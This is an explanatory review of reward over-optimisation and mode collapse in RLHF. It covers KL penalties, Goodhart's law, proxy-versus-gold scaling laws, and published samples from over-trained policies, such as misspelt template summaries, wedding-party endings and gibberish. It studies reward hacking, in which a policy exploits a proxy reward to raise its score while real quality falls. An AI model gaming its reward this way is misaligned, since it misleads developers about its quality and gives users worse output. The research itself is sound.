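# Over-optimised reward models: the evidence on mode collapse and repetition in long reinforcement learning runs

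## How a learned reward is optimised, and what collapse means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that people prefer. Developers use it for tasks such as writing a summary, a poem or advice to a tenant, where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer. They collect human judgements, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgements, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score well. If the adjustment goes on too long, the score keeps rising while the text gets worse, and in some runs the responses drift towards one template, theme or phrase. People use "collapse" loosely for several of these failures, so readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

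RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. It is now one of several training stages, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers also run reinforcement learning on mathematics and similar tasks with a verifiable reward, which is a check that needs no learned judge, such as comparing a final answer with the known one. No such check exists for tone, style and most open-ended writing, so developers still use a learned reward for these.

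### The three steps

The procedure starts from a model that can only continue text. If asked for the capital of France, it may well list similar questions about Germany and Italy. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning, training the model on prompts paired with good responses until it answers in the same form. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the standard recipe, needed only about 10,000 such examples.

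Next comes the reward model. Labellers read two responses to one prompt and pick the better one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gathered 64,832 of these comparisons for summaries of Reddit posts. (In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, another language model does the picking.) The reward model usually begins as a copy of the fine-tuned model, with a new output layer that returns a single number. Write r(x, y) for the score it gives response y to prompt x. Training assumes that the chance of a labeller preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores, passed through the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A difference of 0 means a 50% chance, 1 means 73%, and 2 means 88%. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss for each comparison is

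loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The loss is close to zero when the preferred response scores much higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when they tie, and above 0.69 when the rejected response scores higher. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score has no absolute meaning, and adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by giving the human-written reference summaries an average score of 0.

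The labels in this set-up are noisy. On a subset of the comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, even though the project took unusual care over its labels. The reward model also scores one response at a time, and its input doesn't include what the language model wrote on other occasions, so ten copies of a good answer score as highly as ten different good answers.

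In the last step, the fine-tuned model becomes the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It writes a response, and the reward model scores the finished text. The training algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in responses that scored better than expected, and lowers it for those that scored worse. In the classic algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another network, called the value function, estimates the expected score. PPO also limits each update. Once the probability of a well-rewarded token has risen by more than a set fraction since the policy wrote the sample, the gradient for that token drops to zero. But this limit is relative to the recent policy, not the starting one, so thousands of small updates can still move the policy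 far from where it started.

### The penalised reward

To restrain the journey as a whole, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score. The training reward that Stiennon and colleagues used is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here π(y|x) is the probability of the response under the policy being trained, and π₀(y|x) is its probability under the starting policy, which is the supervised fine-tuned model. The first term favours responses that score well. The second penalises movement away from the starting policy, with a strength β that the developer sets. If training has made a response 100 times more probable, the log ratio is 4.6, and at β = 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.46 from the reward. If training has made the response less probable, the logarithm is negative and the term adds to the reward.

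Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

The sum runs over all possible responses. KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different; with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty, and both follow from writing minus the KL divergence as the entropy of the policy (its spread over responses) plus the average log-probability of its responses under the starting policy. The entropy term rewards the policy for staying varied, which works against collapse onto a single mode, or peak, of the distribution. The log-probability term rewards text that the starting model would plausibly have written, which keeps the responses close to the kind on which the reward model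 was trained. For any β above zero, the ideal policy is exactly the starting policy reweighted by e^(r/β).

The KL penalty gives limited protection against collapse. KL divergence in this direction is large when the trained policy writes what the starting policy almost never wrote, but fairly small when it stops writing things the starting policy often wrote. Suppose a starting policy spreads its answers evenly over ten kinds, and training leaves only one kind without otherwise changing the wording. The KL divergence is then log 10, or 2.3 nats. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.23, which would be offset if the remaining kind scored about 0.26 above the others.

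Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 include this penalty, but many developers who adapted the same code for reasoning tasks with checkable answers have switched it off.

The policy entropy that engineers usually track during a run is the policy's average uncertainty about its next token, a narrower quantity than the entropy over whole responses. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a 99-to-1 choice has 0.06. When entropy is near zero, the policy writes almost the same text every time it gets the same prompt. A higher value doesn't guarantee varied responses, since a policy can be unsure which synonym to use at every step and still tell the same story. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper, separates the diversity of token predictions from the diversity of finished outputs for a similar reason,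 and finds that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently.

Best-of-n sampling also optimises against a reward model, but without further training. The policy generates n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This still moves the distribution of responses, by a distance of log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used it up to n = 60,000, which is about 10 nats; n = 1,000 is about 6. The policy that dropped nine in ten kinds of answer had moved about as far as best-of-26.

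That comparison also shows that a KL figure means little by itself. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare optimisation methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n for similar results. Changes unrelated to the reward increase KL without improving anything, while a small, well-targeted change can substantially alter a policy's behaviour.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and Goodhart's law

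Training maximises the proxy reward, which stands in for a better measure of quality called the gold reward. Ideally the gold reward would be careful human judgement of every response, but that is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead. It labelled the comparisons used to train smaller proxy models, then scored the responses produced by optimising against those proxies.

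Goodhart's law says that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Over-optimisation is an example: training continues past the point where a higher proxy reward brings higher quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation more strictly, as a regime in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward.

The strict definition excludes a milder and more common problem, in which the gold reward keeps rising but more slowly than the proxy. This would happen if the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, because optimisation would select for favourable noise as well as quality. Under Gao and colleagues' assumptions about the noise, the gold reward would never fall. A widening gap between the two curves therefore means that the reward model overestimates the policy's quality, but only a downturn in the gold curve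 shows that further training is doing harm.

As Lambert points out, over-optimisation differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy may earn high proxy rewards even on prompts it has never seen, but the reward measures the wrong thing.

### Four outcomes that share a name

The online essay *Generative AI mode collapse* uses the term broadly, for a general loss of creativity after RLHF or instruction tuning, outputs that sound alike, and models that will not write a poem without rhymes. Other writers use "collapse" for a run whose quality has crashed or a response stuck in a loop. These uses cover at least four different outcomes, and a model can show one without the others.

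**Falling quality at rising reward.** This is over-optimisation proper. Here are two invented summaries of the same post, from early and late in an imaginary run:

The text "Landlord has ignored a broken boiler for two weeks; can I withhold rent?" received a reward of 1.8, while "Tenant seeks thoughtful, expert guidance on a complex and deeply important housing matter." received 3.1.

The later summary no longer mentions the boiler, the landlord or the question. But it repeats no phrases, and the same policy might produce a hundred differently worded summaries that are just as uninformative. Counting repeated words or distinct responses would miss this problem, so someone has to compare the summary with the post.

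**Repetition inside one response.** Two invented samples for the prompt "Write a line about the harbour":

> "The tide comes in and the tide comes in and the tide comes in and the tide"
>
> "Gulls, gulls, gulls above the masts, gulls, gulls above the masts, gulls"

Each line repeats itself, but the two have almost nothing in common, so this policy loops within each response without giving the same response twice. Over-optimisation can cause repetition. Lambert describes policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model raises the score for them. But repetition also has causes that don't involve a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues note that beam search, a way of searching for high-probability text when a model writes, can lead to it. A looping response is therefore poor evidence of over-optimisation unless its reward is also on record.

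**Sameness among responses to one prompt.** Two invented samples for "Suggest a name for my tabby cat":

> "Tiger, for the stripes."
>
> "You could call her Tiger, because of her stripes."

Either answer would satisfy a labeller, and neither repeats itself. The same model might suggest a composer's name for a parrot. But it no longer offers the range of other good names. This can happen even with a flawless reward, as the ten-kinds example suggests, and it happens in practice without a learned judge. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers reduced the number of different answers per question, even where every answer so far had been wrong and variety would have been most useful.

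**Sameness across different prompts.** Two invented openings, one from advice on descaling a kettle and one from advice on a parking fine:

> "Like a gardener tending a quiet plot, begin with white vinegar and a little patience."
>
> "Like a gardener tending a quiet plot, begin by photographing the sign and the ticket."

The advice is sound in both cases and fits the question. A user who asked only about the kettle would notice nothing odd.

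Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, in a paper at the 2024 ICLR machine-learning conference, measured the two kinds of sameness separately, as per-input diversity (among responses to one prompt) and cross-input diversity (across prompts). The two measures overlap, because if every response to every prompt opened the same way, the responses to any one prompt would share that opening too. They differ when a policy draws at random from a small set of openings whatever the prompt. Five samples for one prompt may then look varied, and the repetition becomes visible only over hundreds of prompts. They also differ in the reverse case, when a policy gives one fixed answer per prompt but a different answer for each prompt. Mode collapse in the strict sense means that a policy concentrates on a few kinds of response although many good ones exist. The term covers these two outcomes and neither of the others.

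A weak model can look diverse because it is wrong in many different ways. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, a 2025 workshop paper, therefore counts diversity only among outputs that pass a quality threshold. Without a filter like this, a drop in measured diversity after RLHF could partly reflect the intended removal of bad answers.

Different kinds of evidence reach different outcomes:

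| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Samples that developers published from training runs | That an outcome occurred; a single response is enough to reveal repetition | How often it occurs, and under which settings |
| Experiments with a gold reward model | Over-optimisation, from proxy and gold curves over the same run | Variety, unless someone measures it separately; whether people would agree with the gold model |
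| Theory | Which outcomes follow from the training objective itself | Whether real runs get close to the ideal policy |
| Diversity measurements | Sameness within a prompt, given many samples of each; sameness across prompts, given many prompts | Quality; also the cause, unless the measurements compare stages of training |
| Long runs against AI judges or checkable answers | The order in which outcomes appear, if the developers keep the text as well as the scores | Whether another judge or task would give the same course |
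| Text from released chatbots | Repetition and sameness across prompts in everyday use | The cause, since outsiders rarely know the reward or the training data |
| Comparisons across model sizes | Whether any of the four grows or shrinks with scale | The effect of size alone, if data or reward models also differ |

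## What over-trained models wrote: reports from training runs

Some of the earliest evidence of collapse comes from researchers who over-trained a policy, on purpose or by accident, and then published or described its output. The fullest account is the 2020 summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues, which includes a curve of human preference and sample text from the most heavily optimised end of that curve.

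### A summariser at 250 nats

Stiennon and colleagues tested how hard they could optimise against a reward model before its scores became useless. They used PPO to train policies with KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers then chose between each policy's summaries and human-written summaries of the same posts, and the researchers compared these choices with those predicted from the reward scores.

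Under light optimisation the labellers liked the summaries more, as forecast. With more optimisation their preference fell behind the forecast and the summaries got worse, until the reward model was anti-correlated with the labellers. That is worse than a useless score. A useless score would be a coin toss, whereas here a higher score went with a summary that people liked less. The result meets the strict definition of over-optimisation, and it does so with people as the judges. (Gao and colleagues later traced similar curves with their gold reward model.)

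The reward model in this test was an early 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 47,000 comparisons, which covered human writing, supervised models and a few mildly optimised policies. The only reinforcement learning policy among them had moved 1.8 nats from its starting point, and the strongest best-of-n policy had moved 3.2 nats. The policy whose text Stiennon and colleagues printed had moved 250 nats, so the reward model was scoring text unlike anything in its training data. That policy's summaries run to roughly 50 tokens, or about 5 nats per token. This means it gave a typical token of its own text about 150 times the probability that the starting policy did. Best-of-n sampling would need around 10^109 samples to move as far.

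The study's appendix prints eight of these summaries next to the human-written ones. For a post about a landlord who has not repaired a fridge, the policy's version begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" It goes on to complain about the effect on the lease, swears at the landlord and ends with a plea for help. The other seven follow much the same plan, down to the spelling mistakes:

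| Element of the template | Summaries that contain it (of 8) |
|---|---|
| "negatively effecting" | 8 |
| Three question marks in a row | 8 |
| "thoghtwise" or "thoght wise" | 8 |
| "dumbass" | 8 |
| "pls" | 8 |
| "stubbornly" | 6 |
| A compromise that somebody tried | 6 |
| "postponees" | 4 |

Stiennon and colleagues call the summaries long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but add that they still reflect the rough gist of the post. That is fair for the summaries about the fridge and the roommate who pockets somebody else's rent, but it seems generous for some of the others. One human summary describes a person who left a password saved on a work computer, and whose replacement now watches Netflix all day. The policy's version describes an employee who keeps postponing a replacement, and mentions neither the password nor Netflix. The policy also described a person laid off almost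 a year ago, in debt and struggling for motivation, as a "kid" who puts off finding a job for medical reasons.

The summaries show sameness across different prompts, one of the four outcomes that people call collapse. This sameness appeared as quality fell and reward rose. The summaries do not loop. We can't tell from the samples whether the policy also gave one fixed answer to each post, because the appendix has only one summary per post.

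The training data may explain this template, though the explanation is untested. About two thirds of the Reddit posts concerned relationships, and many of the posters wanted advice. The labellers were told that good coverage included matching the purpose of the post, such as asking for advice. A summary with a difficult person, a failed compromise and a cry for help would therefore suit a large share of the posts. Length probably mattered too. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the shorter version 76% of the time, but even the project's later and larger reward model did so only 63% of the time. The swearing may have arisen because the researchers had filtered the more profane summaries out of the supervised training data, leaving the reward model too few to learn that labellers disliked them.

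Ordinary training in the same project stayed far from this point. Against the early reward model, policies trained at β = 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 ended 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from their starting point, respectively. The researchers then retrained the reward model on about 17,500 extra labeller comparisons, roughly 12,000 of which included a summary from one of these three policies. The two final policies ended 14 and 18 nats out, and labellers still preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time after an adjustment for length. The policy that wrote the printed template was about 14 times as far out as the 18-nat policy.

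Stiennon and colleagues ran best-of-n sampling, up to n = 2,048, against their reward models and against ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a reference. Optimising ROUGE stopped helping sooner, and at a much lower level of human preference. The rise and fall in human preference therefore also occurs with targets other than reward models.

### The wedding parties

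The best-known account of this kind has no published samples. Paul Christiano, who worked on the summarisation study, told it to the writer of an online essay on mode collapse, who published it in 2022. While Christiano was at OpenAI, he and his colleagues accidentally over-optimised a GPT policy against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever story they gave the policy to continue, it ended up describing a wedding party. Usually the plot led there sensibly, but at least once the policy ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

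The account is second-hand and includes no prompt count, β value or reward curve. The team had tried only prompts from a fiction dataset, so "whatever the prompt" means a wide range of stories, and "inevitably" is one person's recollection. Still, the report is plausible because a reward of this kind should produce the behaviour it describes.

A sentiment model scores how cheerful a text is, and a wedding is about as cheerful at the end of a war story as at the end of a romance, so the highest-scoring ending is the same for every prompt. One reply to the essay suggested that the sentiment model was weak and was more confident about weddings than about other happy events. Even a small difference in score would be enough to make weddings dominate when β is low. Suppose a wedding scores 5 and a good harvest 4, and the starting policy would end a story with a wedding once in 1,000 attempts and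 with a harvest once in 20. After reweighting by e^(r/β) with β = 1, the harvest is still 18 times as likely as the wedding. At β = 0.1, the wedding is 440 times as likely as the harvest. The same arithmetic applies to any story that the starting policy could end with a wedding.

The summariser's reward did depend on the prompt. Its reward model read the post along with the summary, and had learned from labellers who marked summaries down for leaving out the main facts. Its score can be pictured as two parts:

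r(x, y) = f(x, y) + g(y)

Here f measures how well summary y fits post x, and g is the reward a summary gets regardless of the post. Maximising g produces the same phrases for every post, which would account for the misspellings and the plea. Maximising f keeps details from the post, such as the fridge, in the summary. For the sentiment reward, f is close to zero, so only the KL penalty ties the ending to the story. The split is a simplification, since real reward models don't separate the two parts, but it fits both cases.

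### The 2019 experiments: gibberish, copying and a reversed sign

Samples published a year before the summarisation study support this account. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) trained the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In one set of tasks, the model continued excerpts from books in a positive or vividly descriptive style. Labellers judged only the style, and the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

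They also showed samples from a policy trained without the penalty. It wrote the same string in all six samples, two for each of three different excerpts: "!! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily easily!" The samples are nonsense, and they show repetition within a response, sameness among responses to the same prompt and sameness across prompts.

In another run the researchers replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy alone. The six samples now differed in wording, but all were gibberish and all contained "Love this ride instantly". Since the entropy part of the KL penalty did little more than vary the wording in these samples, the part that favours plausible text must have been mainly responsible for keeping the continuations sensible.

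The project's summarisation policies failed less obviously. After training on 60,000 human labels, they mostly copied, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. When Ziegler and colleagues started instead from a model with supervised fine-tuning on summaries, the figures were 6% and 30%.

Labellers preferred the copied summaries to the human-written ones in 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84% on news. They slightly preferred summaries that were just the first three sentences of the source to the model's copied ones. Their instructions included penalising inaccuracy but not copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 6 for each from the model before any fine-tuning. Copying is also quick to check, so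 a labeller in a hurry could use it as a test of accuracy.

The policy gave the labellers what they chose, and the reward model predicted their choices well enough, so this should not be classed as over-optimisation. The mismatch was between the labellers and the researchers. In four-way comparisons, where guessing gives 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with the labellers less than half the time. The sameness was also unusual. The policies applied one method, copying, to every source, but the text differed with the source and repeated itself very little, so a count of distinct phrases would not have revealed the problem. Even the place they copied from varied. On news articles in general, 78% of the summaries copied from the very beginning, but only 1% did when the article opened with a standard preamble.

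To address this, the following year's study used batches of labels instead of a continuous stream and kept researchers in much closer contact with labellers.

An accident in the 2019 project contrasts with all of these cases. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy trained towards whatever labellers would like least. This would normally have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the net effect was to keep the policy close to natural language. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the policy soon wrote only those, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem after the run had finished.

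As with the wedding parties, the model wrote fluent text on one theme for every prompt. Yet the reward model had correctly identified what labellers would hate, so convergence on a theme is weak evidence that a reward model is faulty. It shows that some kind of text earned a high reward whatever the prompt, and that the training was strong enough to reach it.

### Apologies, tech support and platitudes

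Similar habits appeared in question answering. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) tried to get the benefits of RLHF without PPO, using LLaMA-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model. Their method runs best-of-n sampling (with n = 16, for example), trains the model to imitate the highest-scoring response, and repeats. They also trained ordinary RLHF models for comparison.

Some of their models collapsed. The most common forms were an apology with a refusal to answer, an invented message in which the model claimed to be on the tech support team of a big technology company, and an irrelevant platitude added to the end of each response. A labeller might reward a polite refusal or a kind closing line once, but the reward model gives it the same credit every time it appears.

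Mukobi and colleagues then measured the problem. They took pairs of responses to prompts from the same dataset and computed METEOR, a machine translation score for how closely a translation matches a reference. A high average means that the model gives similar responses to different questions. Without the KL penalty, the model reached the highest rewards, but its responses became very similar. With a KL coefficient of 0.35, rewards settled slightly lower and similarity stayed close to that of the original LLaMA. That comparison used two runs, but the researchers also tested coefficients from 0 to 0.5 with five random seeds. Starting from a model that already followed instructions gave a wider range of settings with high reward and low similarity.

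Some of the datasets consist largely of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. A model that properly refuses them will give similar responses, so a rise in similarity on those prompts could be partly intended.

The result about the KL penalty also doesn't carry straight over to RLHF, because SuperHF computes KL(π₀‖π) instead of the usual KL(π‖π₀). SuperHF's version is large when the trained model drops things that the starting model often wrote, so it protects against lost variety much better. In the earlier example of ten equally common kinds of answer, suppose training leaves nine of them with a total probability of 1 in 10,000. The usual divergence stays at about 2.3 nats, while SuperHF's is about 8 and keeps growing as the nine kinds get rarer.

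Mukobi and colleagues kept a second reward model, trained on different prompts, for testing and found that it tended to score responses much as the training reward model did. It gave little warning that both RLHF models and the SuperHF model trained directly from LLaMA would drop well down the ranking when GPT-4 chose between responses. The researchers suggest that these models may have over-optimised their reward. The SuperHF model that started from an instruction-following model came top.

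### A collapse that RLHF did not cause

The online essay that carried the wedding story was mainly about another model, text-davinci-002, which OpenAI offered to developers in 2022. The essay, and originally its title, attributed the model's habits to RLHF. When asked whether bugs are real, the model kept replying that there was no one answer. When asked for a random number up to 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the older davinci model, which had no such fine-tuning, spread its choices fairly evenly with a slight preference for 42. Text-davinci-002 also repeatedly gave one short story much the same ending. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, did not help. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent before it became varied.

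The writer then heard from several credible sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and added a correction. OpenAI's documentation from late November 2022 describes the method as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI listed the model under the InstructGPT name, and its InstructGPT paper describes RLHF. The writer had discussed the model's odd behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and none had objected to the RLHF claim.

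The same documentation lists a successor, text-davinci-003, that OpenAI did train by reinforcement learning against a reward model. A reader who repeated the random-number test on it found a spread closer to davinci's than to text-davinci-002's, the opposite of what you would expect from the essay's first title. But one test on one pair of models is weak evidence, and some of the other tests did not transfer because the newer model answered in a different format.

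Human judgement still shaped text-davinci-002, because training on only the top-rated outputs is a form of selection. SuperHF does something similar with a reward model in place of the raters. But the correction means we can't infer from a model's collapse that reinforcement learning caused it. Anyone who sees only the finished model can't tell which stage of training narrowed it. The over-trained summariser is better evidence on this point, because its developers knew the reward, the penalty and the starting policy.

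### How often it happens

These reports show that such collapses occur, but none gives a rate. Stiennon and colleagues pushed their policy to 250 nats to see what would go wrong. Mukobi and colleagues report many examples in some of their models but give no count. They also report that 37% of their RLHF runs diverged during a search for good settings, but in those runs the training loss exploded, which is a different failure.

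Selective reporting could bias the record in either direction. The published cases are probably more extreme than the typical one, because a policy that ends every story with a wedding makes a better anecdote than one that writes slightly duller summaries. On the other hand, a company that notices a stock phrase halfway through a run can change the settings and never mention it. Anthropic chose to publish the stock phrases of its over-trained Constitutional AI models, which learned from an AI judge.

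Even for a model that anyone could query, the examples people chose to show were a poor guide to how often it behaved that way. One reader got the impression from the essay's samples that text-davinci-002 dodged the question about bugs about 90% of the time. Another reader measured it and found that about 36% of replies began with the dodge, and that the model gave a straight answer more than 95% of the time when asked to answer clearly and concisely.

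## Experiments with a stand-in for the human judge

Finding out how much optimisation is too much requires measuring quality repeatedly during training, for many reward models and settings. Reports of collapsed policies don't provide those measurements. The gold reward model that Gao and colleagues used in 2022 made them affordable, and most later experiments on over-optimisation copy that design.

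### How the design works

Gao and colleagues took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons, and treated the scores of this "gold" model as the truth. A policy wrote pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions. The gold model scored both responses, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. This gave them 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which they set aside for testing.

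They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000. Unlike human labels, the gold model's labels are always consistent with one another, so they contained no noise.

Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by PPO or by best-of-n sampling, and scored its responses with the gold model along the way. They shifted all scores to give the starting policy an average of 0, so a negative gold score means the policy has become worse than it was before optimisation. They left out the KL penalty in all but one set of runs.

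As optimisation went on, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell.

### Two laws for the gold score

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score R against d, the square root of the KL divergence. The square root is a natural scale because KL behaves like a squared distance: for small changes, moving the policy twice as far gives four times the KL. Two short formulas fitted the curves:

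best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are fitted to the curves, and they differ between the two methods and between proxies. This β is different from the β that weights the KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast the policy improves at first, and β sets how soon it stops improving. The researchers attribute the β term mainly to proxies scoring text unlike their training data.

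For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero at d = α/β, which is four times the KL of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope of the curve is

dR/dd = α − β log d − β

At the peak the slope is zero, so log d* = α/β − 1, and

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

Putting this back into the formula gives a peak height of βd*. The score returns to zero when log d = α/β. At that point d is e times as large as at the peak, and the KL is about 7.4 times as large.

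Take invented coefficients α = 0.9 and β = 0.3. Then α/β is 3, d* is e² or about 7.4, and the peak is at a KL of about 55:

| KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.75 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 2.22 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 2.09 |
| 200 | 14.1 | 1.49 |
| 403 | 20.1 | 0.00 |
| 600 | 24.5 | −1.46 |

The curve is broad near its peak for any α and β. If u = d/d*, the gold score is u(1 − log u) times its peak value, so half the peak's KL gives about 95% of the best possible gain, and twice the peak's KL gives 92%. A run that stops early therefore loses little, and a moderate overshoot would be hard to notice. Serious harm takes several times the peak's KL. This is at least consistent with the results from the 2020 summarisers. Labellers still liked their summaries at 14 and 18 nats, but by 250 nats the summaries had become misspelt pleas.

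The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried versions with a finite slope there, but these fitted or extrapolated less well.

A formula with two adjustable coefficients can fit many existing curves, so predicting new data is a better test. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted the new scores when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. They also fitted the reinforcement learning formula to the early part of each curve and extrapolated it, but this is a weaker test because they had chosen that formula after seeing the whole curves.

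"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" gives no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. This limits the practical use of its laws, because the proxy curve is the only one a developer gets without extra work, and nobody can estimate α and β from it.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall in direct preference methods, which do not train a separate reward model.

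### Larger proxies and more comparisons

Larger proxies were harder to over-optimise. In the reinforcement learning runs of Gao and colleagues, α hardly changed with the size of the proxy, while β fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count. Small changes in β matter a great deal because the position of the peak depends exponentially on α/β. In the invented example, cutting β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from 55 nats to 181 and raises it from 2.2 to 3.4. (Replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion one made little difference to over-optimisation.)

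More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did barely better than a coin toss on new pairs, and optimising against them achieved little. The researchers checked whether the small datasets had given the proxies too few training steps, and found that the data lacked variety instead. A coin toss has a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and four passes over the same 2,000 reduced it to 0.684, with no change in the gold score after optimisation. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655 and gave a much better gold score.

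The larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass the threshold. Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be an artefact of their set-up.

They could not find a clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes a law for the gain itself, from a larger version of the experiment. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. With M for the number of comparisons and K for the KL that the policy may spend, the gold score rose roughly in proportion to

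√min(log M, K)

The argument behind this treats optimisation as picking the best item from a random sample. If the quality of responses follows a bell curve, the best of N responses lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so they cannot identify anything better than the best of those. A policy that has moved K nats from its starting point can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations. The lower of the two limits applies, so once K passes log M, further optimisation brings no more real gain and can only exploit the proxy's errors.

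The law fitted the measured scores closely, with R² between 97% and 99%. If the law is right, increasing the number of comparisons M from 1,000 to a million doubles log M and raises the attainable gain by only about 41%. The experiments used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of the starting policy's responses, not PPO. For 300,000 comparisons log M is only 12.6 nats, but PPO needs much more KL for the same gain, so that figure does not show when a PPO run should stop.

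### What a KL penalty changes

In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty at several weights. A heavier penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but at any given KL, the gold score was the same with a penalty as without one. Like early stopping, the penalty changed where on the curve a run ended but left the curve the same. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold, so the researchers left it out of their other runs. They warned that they had seen some evidence that the result was particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training.

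According to Lambert's textbook, however, a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL, although training may take more steps to reach that KL. The two claims conflict directly, but given the warning about hyperparameters, either could be true in a particular set-up.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with open models, using a policy of 1.4 billion parameters, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion and a gold model of 7 billion. In half of their experiments they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among labellers. With a single proxy trained on the noisy labels, stopping the gold score from falling required a penalty weight of 0.2, and the policy then gained significantly less. Stopping training too early would also reduce the gain.

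Other work suggests why limiting a policy's distance from its starting point is the wrong approach. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares several KL penalty weights with a method that keeps the policy to the kinds of response found in the reward model's training data. The gold score kept rising only near the starting policy under the KL penalty, but continued to rise at larger distances under the other method. KL measures how far a policy has moved but not in which direction, and a reward model may be reliable far from the starting policy in one direction and wrong after a few nats in another.

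Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the reward's gradient, which steers training towards flatter regions of the reward. They argue that policies often exploit narrow spikes in the proxy reward, where a slightly different response would score much lower. In GPT-judged comparisons, the resulting policies did better than those trained with a KL penalty. The researchers also got good results by keeping the KL penalty but periodically resetting the policy it measures distance from.

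Their proof assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model chooses among discrete tokens, and they acknowledge that it does not rule out regions where the reward is flat but wrong. A theme such as weddings, which earns a high reward however the policy words it, might be such a region. Both this paper and the 2025 one also present a new method as an alternative to the KL penalty, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

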